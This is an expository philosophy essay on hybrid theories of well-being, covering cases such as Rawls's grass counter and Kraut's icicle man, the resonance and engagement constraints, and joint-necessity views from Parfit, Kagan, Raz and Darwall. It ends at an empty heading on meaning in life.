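# Hybrid theories of well-being and the requirement that goods be endorsed

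## Well-being and the case for combining two kinds of theory

A person's well-being is how well their life goes for them. Philosophers ask which things, in themselves, make a life better for the person living it, and why. Many of their answers are either subjective or objective theories. Subjective theories hold that things are good for a person because of that person's favouring attitudes, such as liking, enjoying, wanting or valuing. For example, Pallies (2025) writes in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* that having a cat is good for him because he loves cats. Objective theories hold that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes. Hybrid theories combine elements of both. Roughly, they hold that a life goes well when it contains things worth having and the person enjoys, wants or endorses them.

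Well-being is what is good for a person, which is distinct from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry points out that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not make the giver's own life go better. An admirable or useful life can also be a wretched one to live. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, considers someone who wants to shove pedestrians in front of buses. A desire theorist will say that he is better off for succeeding, and Bruckner does not count this against the theory, because it is not a theory of whether he acts well.

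An intrinsic good benefits a person in itself, not only through what it leads to. Money is the usual contrast, since it helps only through what it buys. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, uses the example of a man who longs to ride a motorcycle at high speed while drunk. A desire theorist can hold that the ride is intrinsically good for him but disastrous overall, because the likely injury will frustrate so many of his other desires. Claims about what contributes to well-being concern a thing taken by itself, so an act can contribute to someone's well-being even if nobody should do it.

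### Three families of theory

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, which has the awkward result that an oyster feeling only faint pleasure could, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human being. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, but critics have long replied that whatever makes a pleasure "higher" must be something other than its pleasantness. The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, while they are unaware that none of it is real. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, and take this to show that they care about more than how things feel. Hedonism is hard to classify as either kind of theory because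 its classification depends on what pleasure is. If a pleasure is just an experience that the person wants to continue, hedonism is very close to a desire theory, but if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, its goodness need not depend on anyone's attitude.

Desire theories hold that a person is better off to the extent that they get what they want. They deal easily with Nozick's experience machine, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating that they have written one. Economists also found these theories convenient because choices, unlike pleasures, can be observed. The simplest version counts whatever the person wants now, which is a problem when an adolescent, furious at his mother, wants for a moment to shoot himself. Later versions count desires over a whole life, or give priority to desires about the shape of that life. Even these have difficulty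 with an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of the alternatives. Many desire theorists therefore turn to idealised attitudes, the ones a person would have if better informed, more rational or more reflective.

Objective-list theories name several things that make a life go better, commonly including knowledge and friendship, without reducing them to pleasure or satisfied desire. Theorists disagree about why things belong on the list. Perfectionists say that the goods on it develop human nature, others appeal to basic needs, and still others think the goods have nothing in common except that each benefits people in its own way. Critics ask how anyone could know what belongs on the list. We can know by reflecting on cases, and relying on this method is not a serious weakness, since hedonists and desire theorists have no other method either.

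### Worthless pursuits

The complaint against subjective theories is that people can want things that do them no good even when they get them. The most famous example comes from a work of political philosophy, *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 (Rawls 1999). Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls admits that we would look for some other explanation, perhaps a neurosis or an early aversion to human company. But he concludes that if enjoying only this is the man's nature, and it can't feasibly be changed, then counting grass is his good.

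Critics of subjective theories have since used the grass counter as a case where that conclusion is plainly false. Bruckner fairly complains that they tend to forget why Rawls introduced him. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life they would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. He also believes that people generally enjoy complex activities more than simple ones, and he used the example to show that his definition would hold even if that belief were wrong.

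The man in Rawls's version enjoys himself, which makes the test less clear, because a reader may feel that he benefits from the enjoyment alone. Richard Kraut gives a cleaner example in *Desire and the Human Good* (1994), where he objects that theories of this kind are "too accepting of desires as we happen to find them". He describes a man whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. The man spends his winters this way, and hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to reach the icicles on tall buildings. Woodard also stipulates that he gets no pleasure from it. Kraut concludes that satisfying this strong desire contributes nothing to the man's well-being.

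Idealising desires might change what some of these people want, and may well change what the orphan in the monastery wants, but nothing in Kraut's description has the icicle man making a mistake. He knows what icicles are and that they melt, and his trucks are an efficient means to his end. Bruckner, who is on the desire theorists' side, makes the general point that people like the icicle man did not get their desires from missing facts or bad reasoning, so there is no reason to expect more facts and better reasoning to take those desires away. Rawls's definition already requires full information, and the grass counter still satisfies it.

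Woodard reports that Shelly Kagan and Chris Heathwood raise a further worry about idealising. They ask why a better-informed desire should count for more than the one a person actually has. If the answer is that informed people want better things, then the theorist has assumed that some things are more worth wanting than others, which is an objective claim presented as a subjective one. I think this worry is less decisive than the first, and a subjectivist can reply that information may simply let a person see what they are choosing, while leaving the verdict to them.

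Desire theorists can also reply by accepting that the icicles are good for the man. Bruckner's own reply is that satisfying a desire benefits someone if and only if they could, when asked, explain what they see in its object in terms that make the attraction intelligible to people who do not share it. He applies the same test to ordinary desires. A woman who watches the sunset every evening, and whose only explanation is that her parents raised her to do so, gains nothing from watching. The icicle man passes if he can say that he loves hearing the icicles crash to the ground, or that he finds the same sort of challenge in knocking them down as a bowler finds in knocking down pins.

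These answers make the man less baffling, but they also change the case. The first restores the pleasure that Woodard removed, and the second adds a test of skill, which an objective-list theorist might include on the list. A hybrid theorist could therefore agree that the man Bruckner describes is better off. The dispute is about the bare version, in which the man has only the desire, and the two sides can offer each other little beyond their intuitions about it.

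### Goods that leave a person cold

An objective theorist can say that knocking down icicles has no value, so doing it adds nothing to the man's life. Things that do have value are harder for the theorist to deal with. Suppose that knowledge is on the theorist's list of goods, and that a student has learned a great deal of organic chemistry under pressure from her family. She takes no interest in it, never wanted it and would not miss it. On a simple objective-list theory, her life is still going better for her, in that respect, than it would if she knew less. People who find this hard to believe usually say that such a good is alien to her. Peter Railton gave this idea its standard form when he wrote that a person's good must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive.

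Objective theorists can weaken this objection. Woodard describes a reply from Guy Fletcher, who notes that many of the usual goods involve positive attitudes. Nobody can have a friend while feeling nothing for anyone, or be happy while disliking every moment. If the list contained only goods of that kind, nobody could do well according to it while caring about nothing. The reply is limited, though, because many lists include knowledge, which does not involve such an attitude. A person may also have a good that does involve one without endorsing that good, like someone who is happy but does not think happiness is worth much. Objective theorists can also accept the charge of élitism that often accompanies this objection, since an élitist theory may be true.

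Idealised attitudes do not resolve the case of the chemistry student either. She might love chemistry if she were better informed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry argues that a theorist who concludes from this that chemistry benefits her now, while she cares nothing for it, has in effect adopted an objective list and is using hypothetical desires to find out what is on it.

### Hybrid and pluralist theories

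*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* identifies these two complaints as the main sources of hybrid theories' appeal. Woodard likewise describes how someone worried about icicles moves from a subjective theory to an objective one, then worries about alienation and feels drawn back. They may then suspect that each theory is right about something, rather than switch back.

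The most direct way to act on that suspicion is to require both things at once. According to Woodard, the leading proposals agree that two conditions are each necessary for a thing to benefit someone, and that together they are sufficient and explain the benefit: (a) the person subjectively engages with the thing, and (b) it is objectively good. Defenders of this joint-necessity theory disagree about what sort of engagement (a) requires, with some choosing enjoyment and others desire or pursuit. On any of these versions, the icicle man's case fails condition (b) and the chemistry student's fails condition (a).

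Hybrid theories of well-being are easily confused with pluralism, the view that well-being has more than one constituent. Woodard distinguishes the constituents of well-being, which are the things a good life is made up of, from the factors that explain why those things are constituents. Hybrid theorists believe there is more than one factor, but they may think there is only one kind of constituent.

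Suppose a second student learns the same chemistry and loves it. A pluralist who lists knowledge and pleasure will say that she has gained two separate benefits and her reluctant classmate has gained one. On a joint-necessity theory that requires enjoyment, she has gained a single benefit, enjoyed knowledge, and her classmate has gained nothing. A pluralist therefore cannot meet the two complaints just by adding pleasure or satisfied desire to a list that includes knowledge, because the knowledge still counts as a benefit for the student who is indifferent to it, and the icicles also count if satisfied desire is on the list.

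Woodard thinks holism is what distinguishes hybrid theories, meaning that how much one factor contributes to well-being depends on the other. Joint necessity is the strict form of holism. A less strict holist could say that the reluctant student gains a little from her knowledge of chemistry, but would have gained more from it if she had enjoyed it. Both complaints still apply to this looser kind of theory, but with less force.

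Holism also blocks an argument for hedonism that Derek Parfit described in the 1980s. Some hedonists claim that knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be no good to a person who did not enjoy it or want it to continue, and they infer that all the value lies in the enjoyment. Parfit objects that this treats the value of a whole as the sum of the values of its parts. Even if knowledge is worth nothing alone, enjoyed knowledge might be worth more than the enjoyment by itself.

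### Enjoying, wanting, valuing and endorsing

"The right attitude" is still vague, and much depends on what it means. Suppose a man sings in an amateur choir.

A singer enjoys a rehearsal if he takes pleasure in the singing while it is happening. He may enjoy a rehearsal he dreaded all day, or be bored by one he looked forward to.

Whether the singer wants to go to choir depends on what "want" means. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who goes to choir voluntarily wants to go. In the other sense, a person wants only what genuinely attracts them. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling of a man who longs for a country walk but reluctantly visits a depressed acquaintance instead. He wants to make the visit in the first sense but not in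 the second. The same is true of the singer on a wet night when only the sofa appeals to him and he goes because the choir is short of tenors.

A singer values his choir if it matters to him in a settled way. He minds when it sings badly and would be sorry if it folded, and this can be true even during a rehearsal that he neither looked forward to nor enjoys. Some philosophers use "valuing" more narrowly, to mean believing that something is good for oneself. That belief is clearly separable from enjoyment, since a singer who believed that nothing was good for him could still enjoy a rehearsal. The philosopher Kelley argues that people with this belief can still be benefited and harmed.

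Finally, he endorses the choir if he has thought about it and judges it worth having in his life. He might value choral music deeply but not endorse his membership, because he has concluded that he should spend Tuesday evenings with his small daughter. Or he might endorse his membership throughout a dull season when he finds little to enjoy.

The difference between wanting and enjoying is a real psychological one. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their theory, first published in 1993, that the brain's mesolimbic dopamine systems produce the motivation to seek a drug but not the pleasure of taking it. They propose that drugs make these systems lastingly oversensitive in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more and more without liking it any better. Parfit had imagined a similar case, in which a drug gives no pleasure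 but causes a very strong desire each morning for another dose, which is always available. A desire theorist who counts every satisfied desire as a benefit seems forced to say that the addict's life has improved.

Heathwood's solution is to count only what genuinely attracts a person, and it also applies to the icicle man. If he is merely disposed to keep hiring trucks, and the prospect of falling ice doesn't appeal to him, then he gains nothing on Heathwood's theory, which reaches this result without invoking objective value. A hybrid theorist who wants to use him against that theory has to suppose that the prospect of falling ice thrills him, and fewer people will be sure that such a man gains nothing.

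## The requirement that a person's good connect with their attitudes

A student who learns chemistry without ever caring about it seems to gain nothing for herself. Philosophers often explain this with the resonance constraint, the claim that nothing is intrinsically good for a person unless it connects with their favouring attitudes. Peter Railton argued in his 1986 paper *Facts and Values* that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what that person finds "in some degree compelling or attractive", or would find so "if he were rational and aware". He thought that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". He limited the claim to what is good for a person, and did not believe that every normative judgement has to engage the person it applies to.

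Fanciullo says in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that more writers quote this passage than he can reasonably list, but they don't agree on what it means. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, finds that the discussion mixes at least four ideas: that a good must fit the person, that it must not alienate them, that it must not leave them emotionally cold, and that they have authority over what it is. Railton's wording is loose enough to allow all four. He does not say which attitude amounts to finding a thing attractive, or whether a person must have that attitude towards the good itself. The words "if he were rational and aware" also allow a thing to be good for someone who in fact feels nothing for it.

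### Valuing, wanting and feeling

Dale Dorsey gave one strict answer in 2017. On his version, a thing is good for a person only if the person takes a valuing attitude, of the right sort, towards that thing. Dorsey thinks people should be sovereign over their own good. (Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint is similar: no part of a life makes it better for the person unless the person endorses it.)

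Fanciullo objects by imagining someone who spends her whole life eating, dancing, reading and playing. She enjoys all of it but never values it. On Dorsey's version, the enjoyment does her no good, and her life is no better for her than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo finds it much more plausible that her life went at least somewhat well. He adds that infants, cats and dogs can't value anything in this sense, though surely some things are good for them.

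Dorsey's defenders can reply that whether the objection succeeds depends on what valuing requires, and Fanciullo concedes that the constraint's implications depend on its precise definition. If wanting the dance to go on is enough, then the woman does value dancing, but the constraint is hardly about valuing any more. If she must also judge that dancing matters, the objection still holds.

Replacing valuing with desire makes the requirement too easy to meet. Fanciullo borrows from Warren Quinn the example of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He has no wish to hear music and sees nothing good in what he is doing. He wants the radios on in the behavioural sense of "want" that Heathwood distinguishes, yet turning them on does not benefit him. Fanciullo also gives the more ordinary case of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family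 manipulates her, and whose religion only shames her. She still goes to the pointless meetings at work, so something must motivate her to go, and if motivation alone were the connection Railton wanted, she would have it.

Ann and the radio man have no positive feelings about what they do. Fanciullo therefore proposes the engagement constraint, on which a thing is intrinsically good for a person only if their having it involves affective engagement. This includes enjoyment, liking, felt desire and some emotions and moods. The person need not direct these feelings at the good itself. Suppose a man has had a great deal of joy and affection from his friends but does not value friendship. Dorsey's version implies that friendship is not good for him, whereas Fanciullo's allows that it is. Both versions imply that Ann's job is not good for her.

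Fanciullo also offers a test for any proposed good. If a possible being could have it without any positive feeling, then it is not good for that being. Pleasure and friendship pass the test. Knowledge fails because the chemistry student has it and feels nothing. A desire theory that counts every satisfied desire fails because the radio man can satisfy his desire without any positive feeling, but a theory limited to felt desires, like Heathwood's, passes.

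The two constraints also have different implications for people who value a thing but get no joy from it. Imagine that Hannah has wanted for years to own a house with a white picket fence, and thinks a good life for her would include one. She buys one and feels empty, although she still wants and values owning it. Dorsey's version allows the house to be good for her. The engagement constraint seems to rule it out, unless her continuing desire involves some warmth. Many people would say that the house leaves Hannah cold, and many would also say that she has something she cares about, so we cannot choose between the constraints by appealing to what leaves a person cold.

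### Attitudes people have and attitudes they would have

People are sometimes indifferent to a thing only because they know too little about it. Railton's own theory deals with this by appealing to idealised attitudes. It defines a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. But Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, points out that someone could get exactly what their informed self wants for them and still see no value in it.

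Connie Rosati tried to close this gap in 1996. She holds that a person's good must be "suited to" them and lie within their motivational capacity, and she gives the actual person a say over the idealisation. Her proposal, two-tier internalism, sets two conditions on anything that is good for a person:

- In the conditions that are ideal for judging her own good, such as full information and rationality, she would want the thing for her actual self. She has to consider this as someone about to step into that self's place.
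- In ordinary good conditions, when she is awake, sober, calm and not depressed, she cares about what she would want in those ideal conditions.

Chemistry could then be good for a student who has no interest in it, but only if she would want it for herself if she knew more, and she already cares what she would want with that knowledge.

Hawkins doubts that any one set of conditions can meet both requirements. The conditions would have to reveal a person's good reliably, and everyone would have to care about what they would want under them. Many people are happy to trust judgements made without full information, and it would be hard to persuade all of them not to. Rosati might answer that if a person does not care about the ideal conditions, then what she would want under them is not good for her. This reply is consistent, but it implies that something can fail to be good for a person simply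 because she is careless about evidence.

Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, rejects internalism, which is roughly the view that a thing can be intrinsically good for a person only if the person is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the view and concludes that none succeeds. He agrees with her that two-tier internalism would be the best way to state it, but argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with two-tier internalism. One of his examples is an ascetic who finds the satisfaction of desire itself unattractive. If desire satisfaction is what benefits people, the ascetic benefits from something he does not care for, so even a desire theory violates internalism, which is supposed to favour such theories.

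A desire theorist can avoid this example by saying that the good is the thing desired rather than the satisfaction of the desire. If the ascetic wants bread, the bread is good for him, and he does want it. But Fanciullo suspects that for any theory there could be someone odd enough not to value the good it proposes, even if that good is the attitude of valuing. If so, either no constraint of this kind is true, as Sarch believes, or the true one is looser than Dorsey's and Rosati's.

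Hawkins proposes a different solution, which she says Sarch did not consider. She separates the goods a person has now from those they could have later, and constrains only the first. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels drained by it, and sees no value in it beyond the wage. Hawkins says she cannot imagine what would convince her that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now. Under her constraint, something a person is aware of is good for them at a given time only if they respond positively to it then or have an ongoing positive engagement with it. Something they are unaware of is good for them at that time only if they would have responded positively had they known of it. The hypothetical changes nothing about the person except that they know of the thing.

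The requirement has a harsh consequence for people with severe depression. If a man is so depressed that he can't respond to his family's love at all, that love is not intrinsically good for him at the time. Hawkins accepts this and thinks it is part of what makes depression so bad. The man's family still has good reason to help, because treatment could return him to a life with many goods in it. Hawkins also doubts that depression ever completely removes a person's capacity to respond positively.

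### Satisfied desires that alienate

If the constraint applies only to goods that people already have, it does not limit how unappealing their future good can be to them now. Alwood reports that Willem van der Deijl has argued against desire theories on this basis, comparing when people benefit with when they feel attracted. Van der Deijl describes a schoolboy, Ben, who loves computer games, hates studying, and sees no appeal in the college-educated life his parents want for him. His parents correctly predict that he will want that life when he has it. If Ben's well-being depends on how far he gets what he wants over his whole life, studying is best for him, even though neither studying nor what it leads to attracts him now.

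A desire theorist will answer that a person only has to be attracted to a benefit when it arrives, and that the adult Ben will want what he has. Van der Deijl accepts that this saves the theory from contradiction, but he thinks it gives up most of what made the constraint appealing. In his other example, an extremely reliable fortune teller tells Sophie that her happy new relationship will end in a miserable marriage, and that she would get far more of what she wants by going back to a former boyfriend. Sophie finds the idea repellent. If a theory implies that her good lies with the former boyfriend, it is hard to see how the fact that she will warm to him later spares her alienation. Van der Deijl adds that hedonism can meet the relaxed constraint equally well, because a pleasure feels good to the person while they have it.

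Hawkins's distinction somewhat weakens these examples. Doing the homework is a good choice for Ben, but it is not an intrinsic good, and she sees no reason why good choices should always attract the people who face them. She imagines an artist, Martha, whose recurrent depressions contribute to her work. Medication would give Martha a better life, with healthy relationships and other satisfying pursuits, but would make her less creative. Martha might know all this and still not want the medication at all. Hawkins thinks taking it could still be her best choice. That seems right, but it means Martha can be wholly unmoved by an accurate account of her own good, which Railton's phrase had suggested was impossible.

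### One instance or the whole kind

Most versions of the constraint require a favouring attitude towards the particular thing supposed to be good. One defender of hedonism thinks this is too demanding, and gives the example of David, who has built his life around learning. David leaves encyclopaedias around the house, does an hour of research every night, and keeps up friendships only with people who like to pass on what they know. One evening, when he has the flu, he reads an entry and learns something, but has no favouring attitude towards having learned it. Joe, who has never been interested in learning anything, reads the same entry. Even that evening, the knowledge seems to suit David in a way that it does not suit Joe.

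In a second case, Bea inherited a hive from her parents and feels obliged to look after it. She thinks bee-keeping is pointless, but it always makes her feel calm, and she welcomes the calm. Cici also thinks bee-keeping is pointless, and she feels only frustration while doing it, apart from enjoying the back massage her partner gives her throughout.

The same philosopher proposes three looser constraints to fit these cases. Each sets a necessary condition on a particular thing's being good for a person:

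- **Favoured kind:** the person has a favouring attitude either towards the thing or towards the kind of thing it is.
- **Non-accidental connection:** either the thing or its kind has a connection with the person's favouring attitudes that is no accident. This might mean that something intrinsic to it helps to explain those attitudes, or that the two would go together across enough of the relevant possible situations.
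- **Capacity to care:** the person can care about the thing or its kind, meaning that they would care about it in enough of the relevant possible situations. Situations that would make their psychology unrecognisable do not count.

The table shows how these and the earlier constraints apply to the four people. "Yes" means only that the constraint does not rule out the thing being good for the person.

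| Constraint | David's new knowledge | Joe's new knowledge | Bea's bee-keeping | Cici's bee-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring attitude towards this very thing | No | No | No | No |
| Valuing (Dorsey) | Only if valuing knowledge in general is enough | No | No | No |
| Two-tier internalism (Rosati) | Depends on his informed self | Depends on his informed self | Depends on her informed self | Depends on her informed self |
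| Positive response or ongoing engagement | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Engagement constraint | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
| Favoured kind | Yes | No | No | No |
| Non-accidental connection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capacity to care | Yes | Only if he could come to care | Probably | Probably not |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. It is doubtful that David meets the engagement constraint, because he feels nothing about the entry that evening. His usual enthusiasm may still count as a positive stance "in connection with" it, in Fanciullo's phrase. We can't tell whether Rosati's constraint is met until we know what each person would want if ideally placed to judge, and whether they care.

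David's case is convincing, but it doesn't require a much weaker constraint. He values knowledge in the settled way that a singer can value his choir through a dull rehearsal, and Hawkins's notion of ongoing engagement already covers that. Bea's case would require a weaker constraint, but it is less convincing. She considers bee-keeping a waste of time but likes the calm, so it is natural to say that the calm is good for her and bee-keeping is her means to it. Someone who says that bee-keeping is intrinsically good for her is relying on the connection they set out to defend.

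A requirement that people be able to care about what benefits them may be too easy to meet. Almost anyone could come to love classical music, but it seems that listening to it could not benefit someone who is and always will be bored by it. The proposal's author replies that a person with no interest in music, the arts, history or harmony might have to become unrecognisable before they cared for it, whereas nobody would become unrecognisable by caring about pleasure. But this reply depends on how much a person must change to become unrecognisable, and people who take up music late in life are still recognisable to their friends.

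### Alienation on every theory

Alwood argues that no theory of well-being can rule out alienation altogether. He describes John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets some ordinary thing he wants, he agrees that he got what he wanted but denies that it benefits him. A desire theorist has to say that John is mistaken. If John makes this mistake every time, he is alienated from his own good, even though the desire theory implies that he keeps benefiting. Alwood thinks the example can be adapted to any other theory, because people can always hold dogmatic and false beliefs about what benefits them.

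A subjectivist might object that John is alienated only from a theory. He wants the things he gets, and that is all the connection a desire theorist requires. Alwood answers by distinguishing complete alienation from substantial alienation. He grants that a desire theory may rule out complete alienation, because John at least has the desire. But hedonists can say the same about pleasure, since it is hard to feel pleasure while being completely alienated from it. So the constraint gives subjectivists no advantage over hedonists.

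John would be less of a problem for a theory on which a thing is good for a person only if they judge it to be. On such a theory, he doesn't benefit from ordinary things, because he denies that they are good for him. According to Kelley, people hold this kind of theory mainly to avoid alienation. Kelley objects that it implies that people who believe nothing is good for them could never benefit from anything.

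Alwood prefers to read the constraint as the claim that a thing is good for a person only if they experience positive affect regarding it. By "affect" he means how good or bad an experience feels, which he thinks need not depend on any attitude. On this reading, many of the people who use the constraint hold theories that fail it. Simple desire theories fail because a desire can be satisfied without the person ever finding out. Railton's own theory fails because someone can find a thing compelling, in Railton's sense, and feel nothing good about it.

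In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble lists the resonance constraint among the three most influential objections to hedonism, and Alwood reports that he advises hedonists simply to reject it. But Bramble also defends the experience requirement, on which a thing can benefit or harm someone only if it affects what their experiences are like, because otherwise it does not "get to" them. This is close to what many people mean by resonance. Anyone who thinks a real achievement is worth more than a convincing hallucination of one will resist both requirements, since the achievement and the hallucination could feel exactly the same.

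### Too close to subjectivism, or too easy to meet

Subjectivists want the constraint to give people a reason to prefer their theories, but the strict versions are poorly suited to this. Dorsey calls a theory subjective if it holds that a thing is good for a person only if, and at least partly because, the person has a favouring attitude towards it. His constraint keeps the "only if" but omits the "because". An objectivist who thinks that knowledge benefits the chemistry student already rejects the "only if", and so is unlikely to accept it as a premise. Alwood raises the same objection to versions based on a person's authority over their own good.

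Subjectivists can reply that examples like Ann and Samia support the constraint independently of any theory. Few people would insist that Ann's religion or Samia's job is intrinsically good for her. But neither woman has any positive response, so their cases support the engagement constraint just as well as they support Dorsey's. They can't show that a person must value each good, or even have a favouring attitude towards it.

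The looser constraints are easier to accept because they exclude less. For example, some hedonists think that pleasure is a distinctive feeling that is good for people whatever their attitudes. Hawkins believes that everyone involuntarily welcomes a pleasure while it lasts, even if they disapprove of it, which would let these hedonists meet her constraint. Some doubt this, because on one interpretation of pain asymbolia, a condition in which people are indifferent to their own pain, they feel the pain but do not mind it, so perhaps someone could feel pleasure without welcoming it. The non-accidental version of the constraint avoids this dispute. It is satisfied because how pleasure feels explains much of what people like, and this holds even for an ascetic who wants no pleasure.

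Some objective lists also satisfy the looser constraints, such as Guy Fletcher's, whose goods (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue) all arguably involve positive attitudes. But these constraints still exclude a list on which knowledge benefits someone who is by nature unable to care about it.

Joint-necessity theories can meet even a strict constraint, because they already require the person to engage with whatever is good for them. They also require that thing to have objective value, so the icicle man still gains nothing. Under Dorsey's definition they would count as subjective, since the attitude partly explains the benefit. We therefore can't use a strict constraint to choose between a hybrid theory and a fully subjective one, and a loose constraint gives no reason to abandon an objective list like Fletcher's.

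To defend the attitude condition, a hybrid theorist needs examples of people less completely cut off than Ann, such as the man who enjoys his friends but does not value friendship. Joint-necessity theorists who require enjoyment can say that his friendships are good for him, but those who require valuing must deny it.

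## Well-being as enjoying, wanting or pursuing what is good

On Woodard's formula for joint-necessity theories, a thing benefits a person if and only if, and because, the person subjectively engages with it and it is objectively good. Joint-necessity theorists disagree about the man who enjoys his friends without valuing friendship because they differ on what counts as subjective engagement. The word "because" in the formula distinguishes their theories from Guy Fletcher's. The goods on Fletcher's list all involve positive attitudes, so he could agree that everything good for a person involves both an attitude and objective value. But he would deny that the attitude is a separate part of the explanation. On his view, friendship benefits people because it is friendship, whereas a joint-necessity theorist thinks its value explains the benefit only together with the person's attitude.

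### One kind of constituent

Woodard treats most joint-necessity theories as special forms of monism, because they usually set two conditions on a single kind of constituent. In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) distinguishes three answers to what the constituent is when someone enjoys, say, knowing chemistry. It could be the knowledge, which benefits her provided that she takes pleasure in it. It could be the pleasure, which benefits her provided that she takes it in something good, and the theory is then a form of hedonism. Or it could be both, each on condition that the other is present, in which case there are two kinds of constituent rather than one.

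Fanciullo rejects all three answers. He objects to the first because knowledge has the same intrinsic features whether or not anyone enjoys it. Pleasure, which has no value of its own on this answer, would somehow have to activate the latent value of knowledge for the person who enjoys it. The second answer avoids this problem because pleasures taken in good things are a distinct class, but it implies that a life of pleasure in worthless things is no better for someone than never having lived. The third answer has both problems.

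The complaint about dormant value is fairly weak. It assumes that whether a thing benefits someone depends only on the thing's own features, which people who accept the resonance constraint already deny. A hybrid theorist can also give a fourth answer, which Woodard mentions, that the constituent of well-being is the complex state of enjoying something good, so neither part has to release the value of the other. The objection about worthless pleasures still applies and is harder to answer.

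### Which attitude

Parfit (1984) ends *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, a survey of theories of well-being, by describing a hybrid theory without committing himself to it. He suggests that what is good for people might be to have knowledge, engage in rational activity, love and be loved, and be aware of beauty, "while strongly wanting just these things". If so, hedonists and objective-list theorists have each mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one.

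Parfit writes of wanting in some of these sentences and of pleasure in others. He argues earlier that pleasures have in common that people want them while having them, which may be why he switches between the two. But one of his examples, taken from James Griffin, shows how someone can want a state without enjoying it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Suppose he took no pleasure in thinking. Then his clear thinking was good for him if condition (a) requires wanting, but not if it requires enjoyment. Parfit advises against stretching the word "pleasant" to cover Freud's state.

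Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan both define well-being in terms of enjoyment. Adams (2002), in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, describes well-being as a life characterised by "enjoyment of the excellent". Kagan (2009), in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good*, holds that a person is well off if and only if there are objective goods in their life and they take pleasure in having them. These views differ because something can be excellent in Adams's sense, such as a sunset, without being a good that anyone has. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, reports that Kagan is also attracted to counting things that are not states of the person, such as other people's knowledge. A teacher who delights in what her pupils have learned would then be better off because they learned it. Hurka thinks this is hard to reconcile with Kagan's earlier claim that a person's well-being depends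 only on their intrinsic properties.

Other hybrid theorists replace enjoyment with desire. In *Fittingness and Well-Being*, Hooker (2024) sets out a simple version, on which getting what one wants is a benefit only if it has value that does not depend on anyone's wanting it, so that the desire fits its object. His character Archibald strongly wants people to envy him. He wants this for its own sake and has made no factual mistake. If being envied has no objective value, then on this version Archibald gains nothing when people envy him.

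Kraut's 1994 theory requires that a person love something, that it be worth loving, and that the person be related to it in the right way. Woodard takes "loving" to cover a range of attitudes that includes desire. The third condition is needed because people can love good things they are cut off from. An exile who can never speak to his children again may love them as much as any father does, but he has lost most of what was good for him in being their father. Kraut later gave up this view, and by 2007 he thought satisfying desires had no part in explaining what is good for people.

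Joseph Raz thinks that well-being consists mainly in success, through one's own efforts, in pursuing worthwhile goals. Woodard explains that "goals" here include relationships and commitments as well as projects and ambitions. Raz also argues for condition (b) from the person's own point of view. People pursue their goals because they believe them to be worthwhile, so a person whose goal is worthless has reasoned badly about what to do and has failed at something they were trying to get right. This is a good argument against someone who believes that knocking down icicles is important. It has less force against a man who just wants to knock them down and has never thought it worth doing, though a defender of Raz could say that this man, like the man who turns on radios, has an urge rather than a goal.

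Stephen Darwall's essay *Valuing Activity* (1999) opens with a newspaper photograph of the pianist David Golub accompanying two singers. All three are performing at the height of their powers, and Golub is grinning as if amazed that anyone pays him to do it. Darwall takes the photograph to illustrate the "Aristotelian Thesis", that a good life consists of excellent and distinctively human activity. According to Metapsychology's review of his later book, *Welfare and Rational Care*, he means activities in which people appreciate the worth of things whose worth is "agent-neutral", meaning that it does not depend on who appreciates it. Appreciation is not quite the same as enjoyment, since a pianist with a fever might fully appreciate the music while longing for the concert to end.

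In *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006), Raz places Darwall's view in the same family as his own and traces that family back to Aristotle. Neither accepts the formula in its strict form. Woodard points out that Raz allows biological needs to affect a person's well-being whatever their goals, and that Darwall claims only to describe the major constituents of a good life. On Raz's view, a good night's sleep could therefore benefit someone without counting as success in any of their goals.

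In *The Good Life as the Life in Touch with the Good*, Lovett and Riedener object that theories built on enjoyment or appreciation are too passive. They think that painting the *Last Supper* was good for Leonardo da Vinci beyond any appreciation of the finished picture. The charge of passivity is unfair to Darwall, whose pianist plays the music and doesn't only listen to it. Adams and Kagan can answer that painting a masterpiece was one of the goods Leonardo enjoyed. But Lovett and Riedener believe that painting it would have given him a benefit that no enjoyment of having painted it could explain, and anyone who agrees has to reject condition (a).

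### Meaning in life

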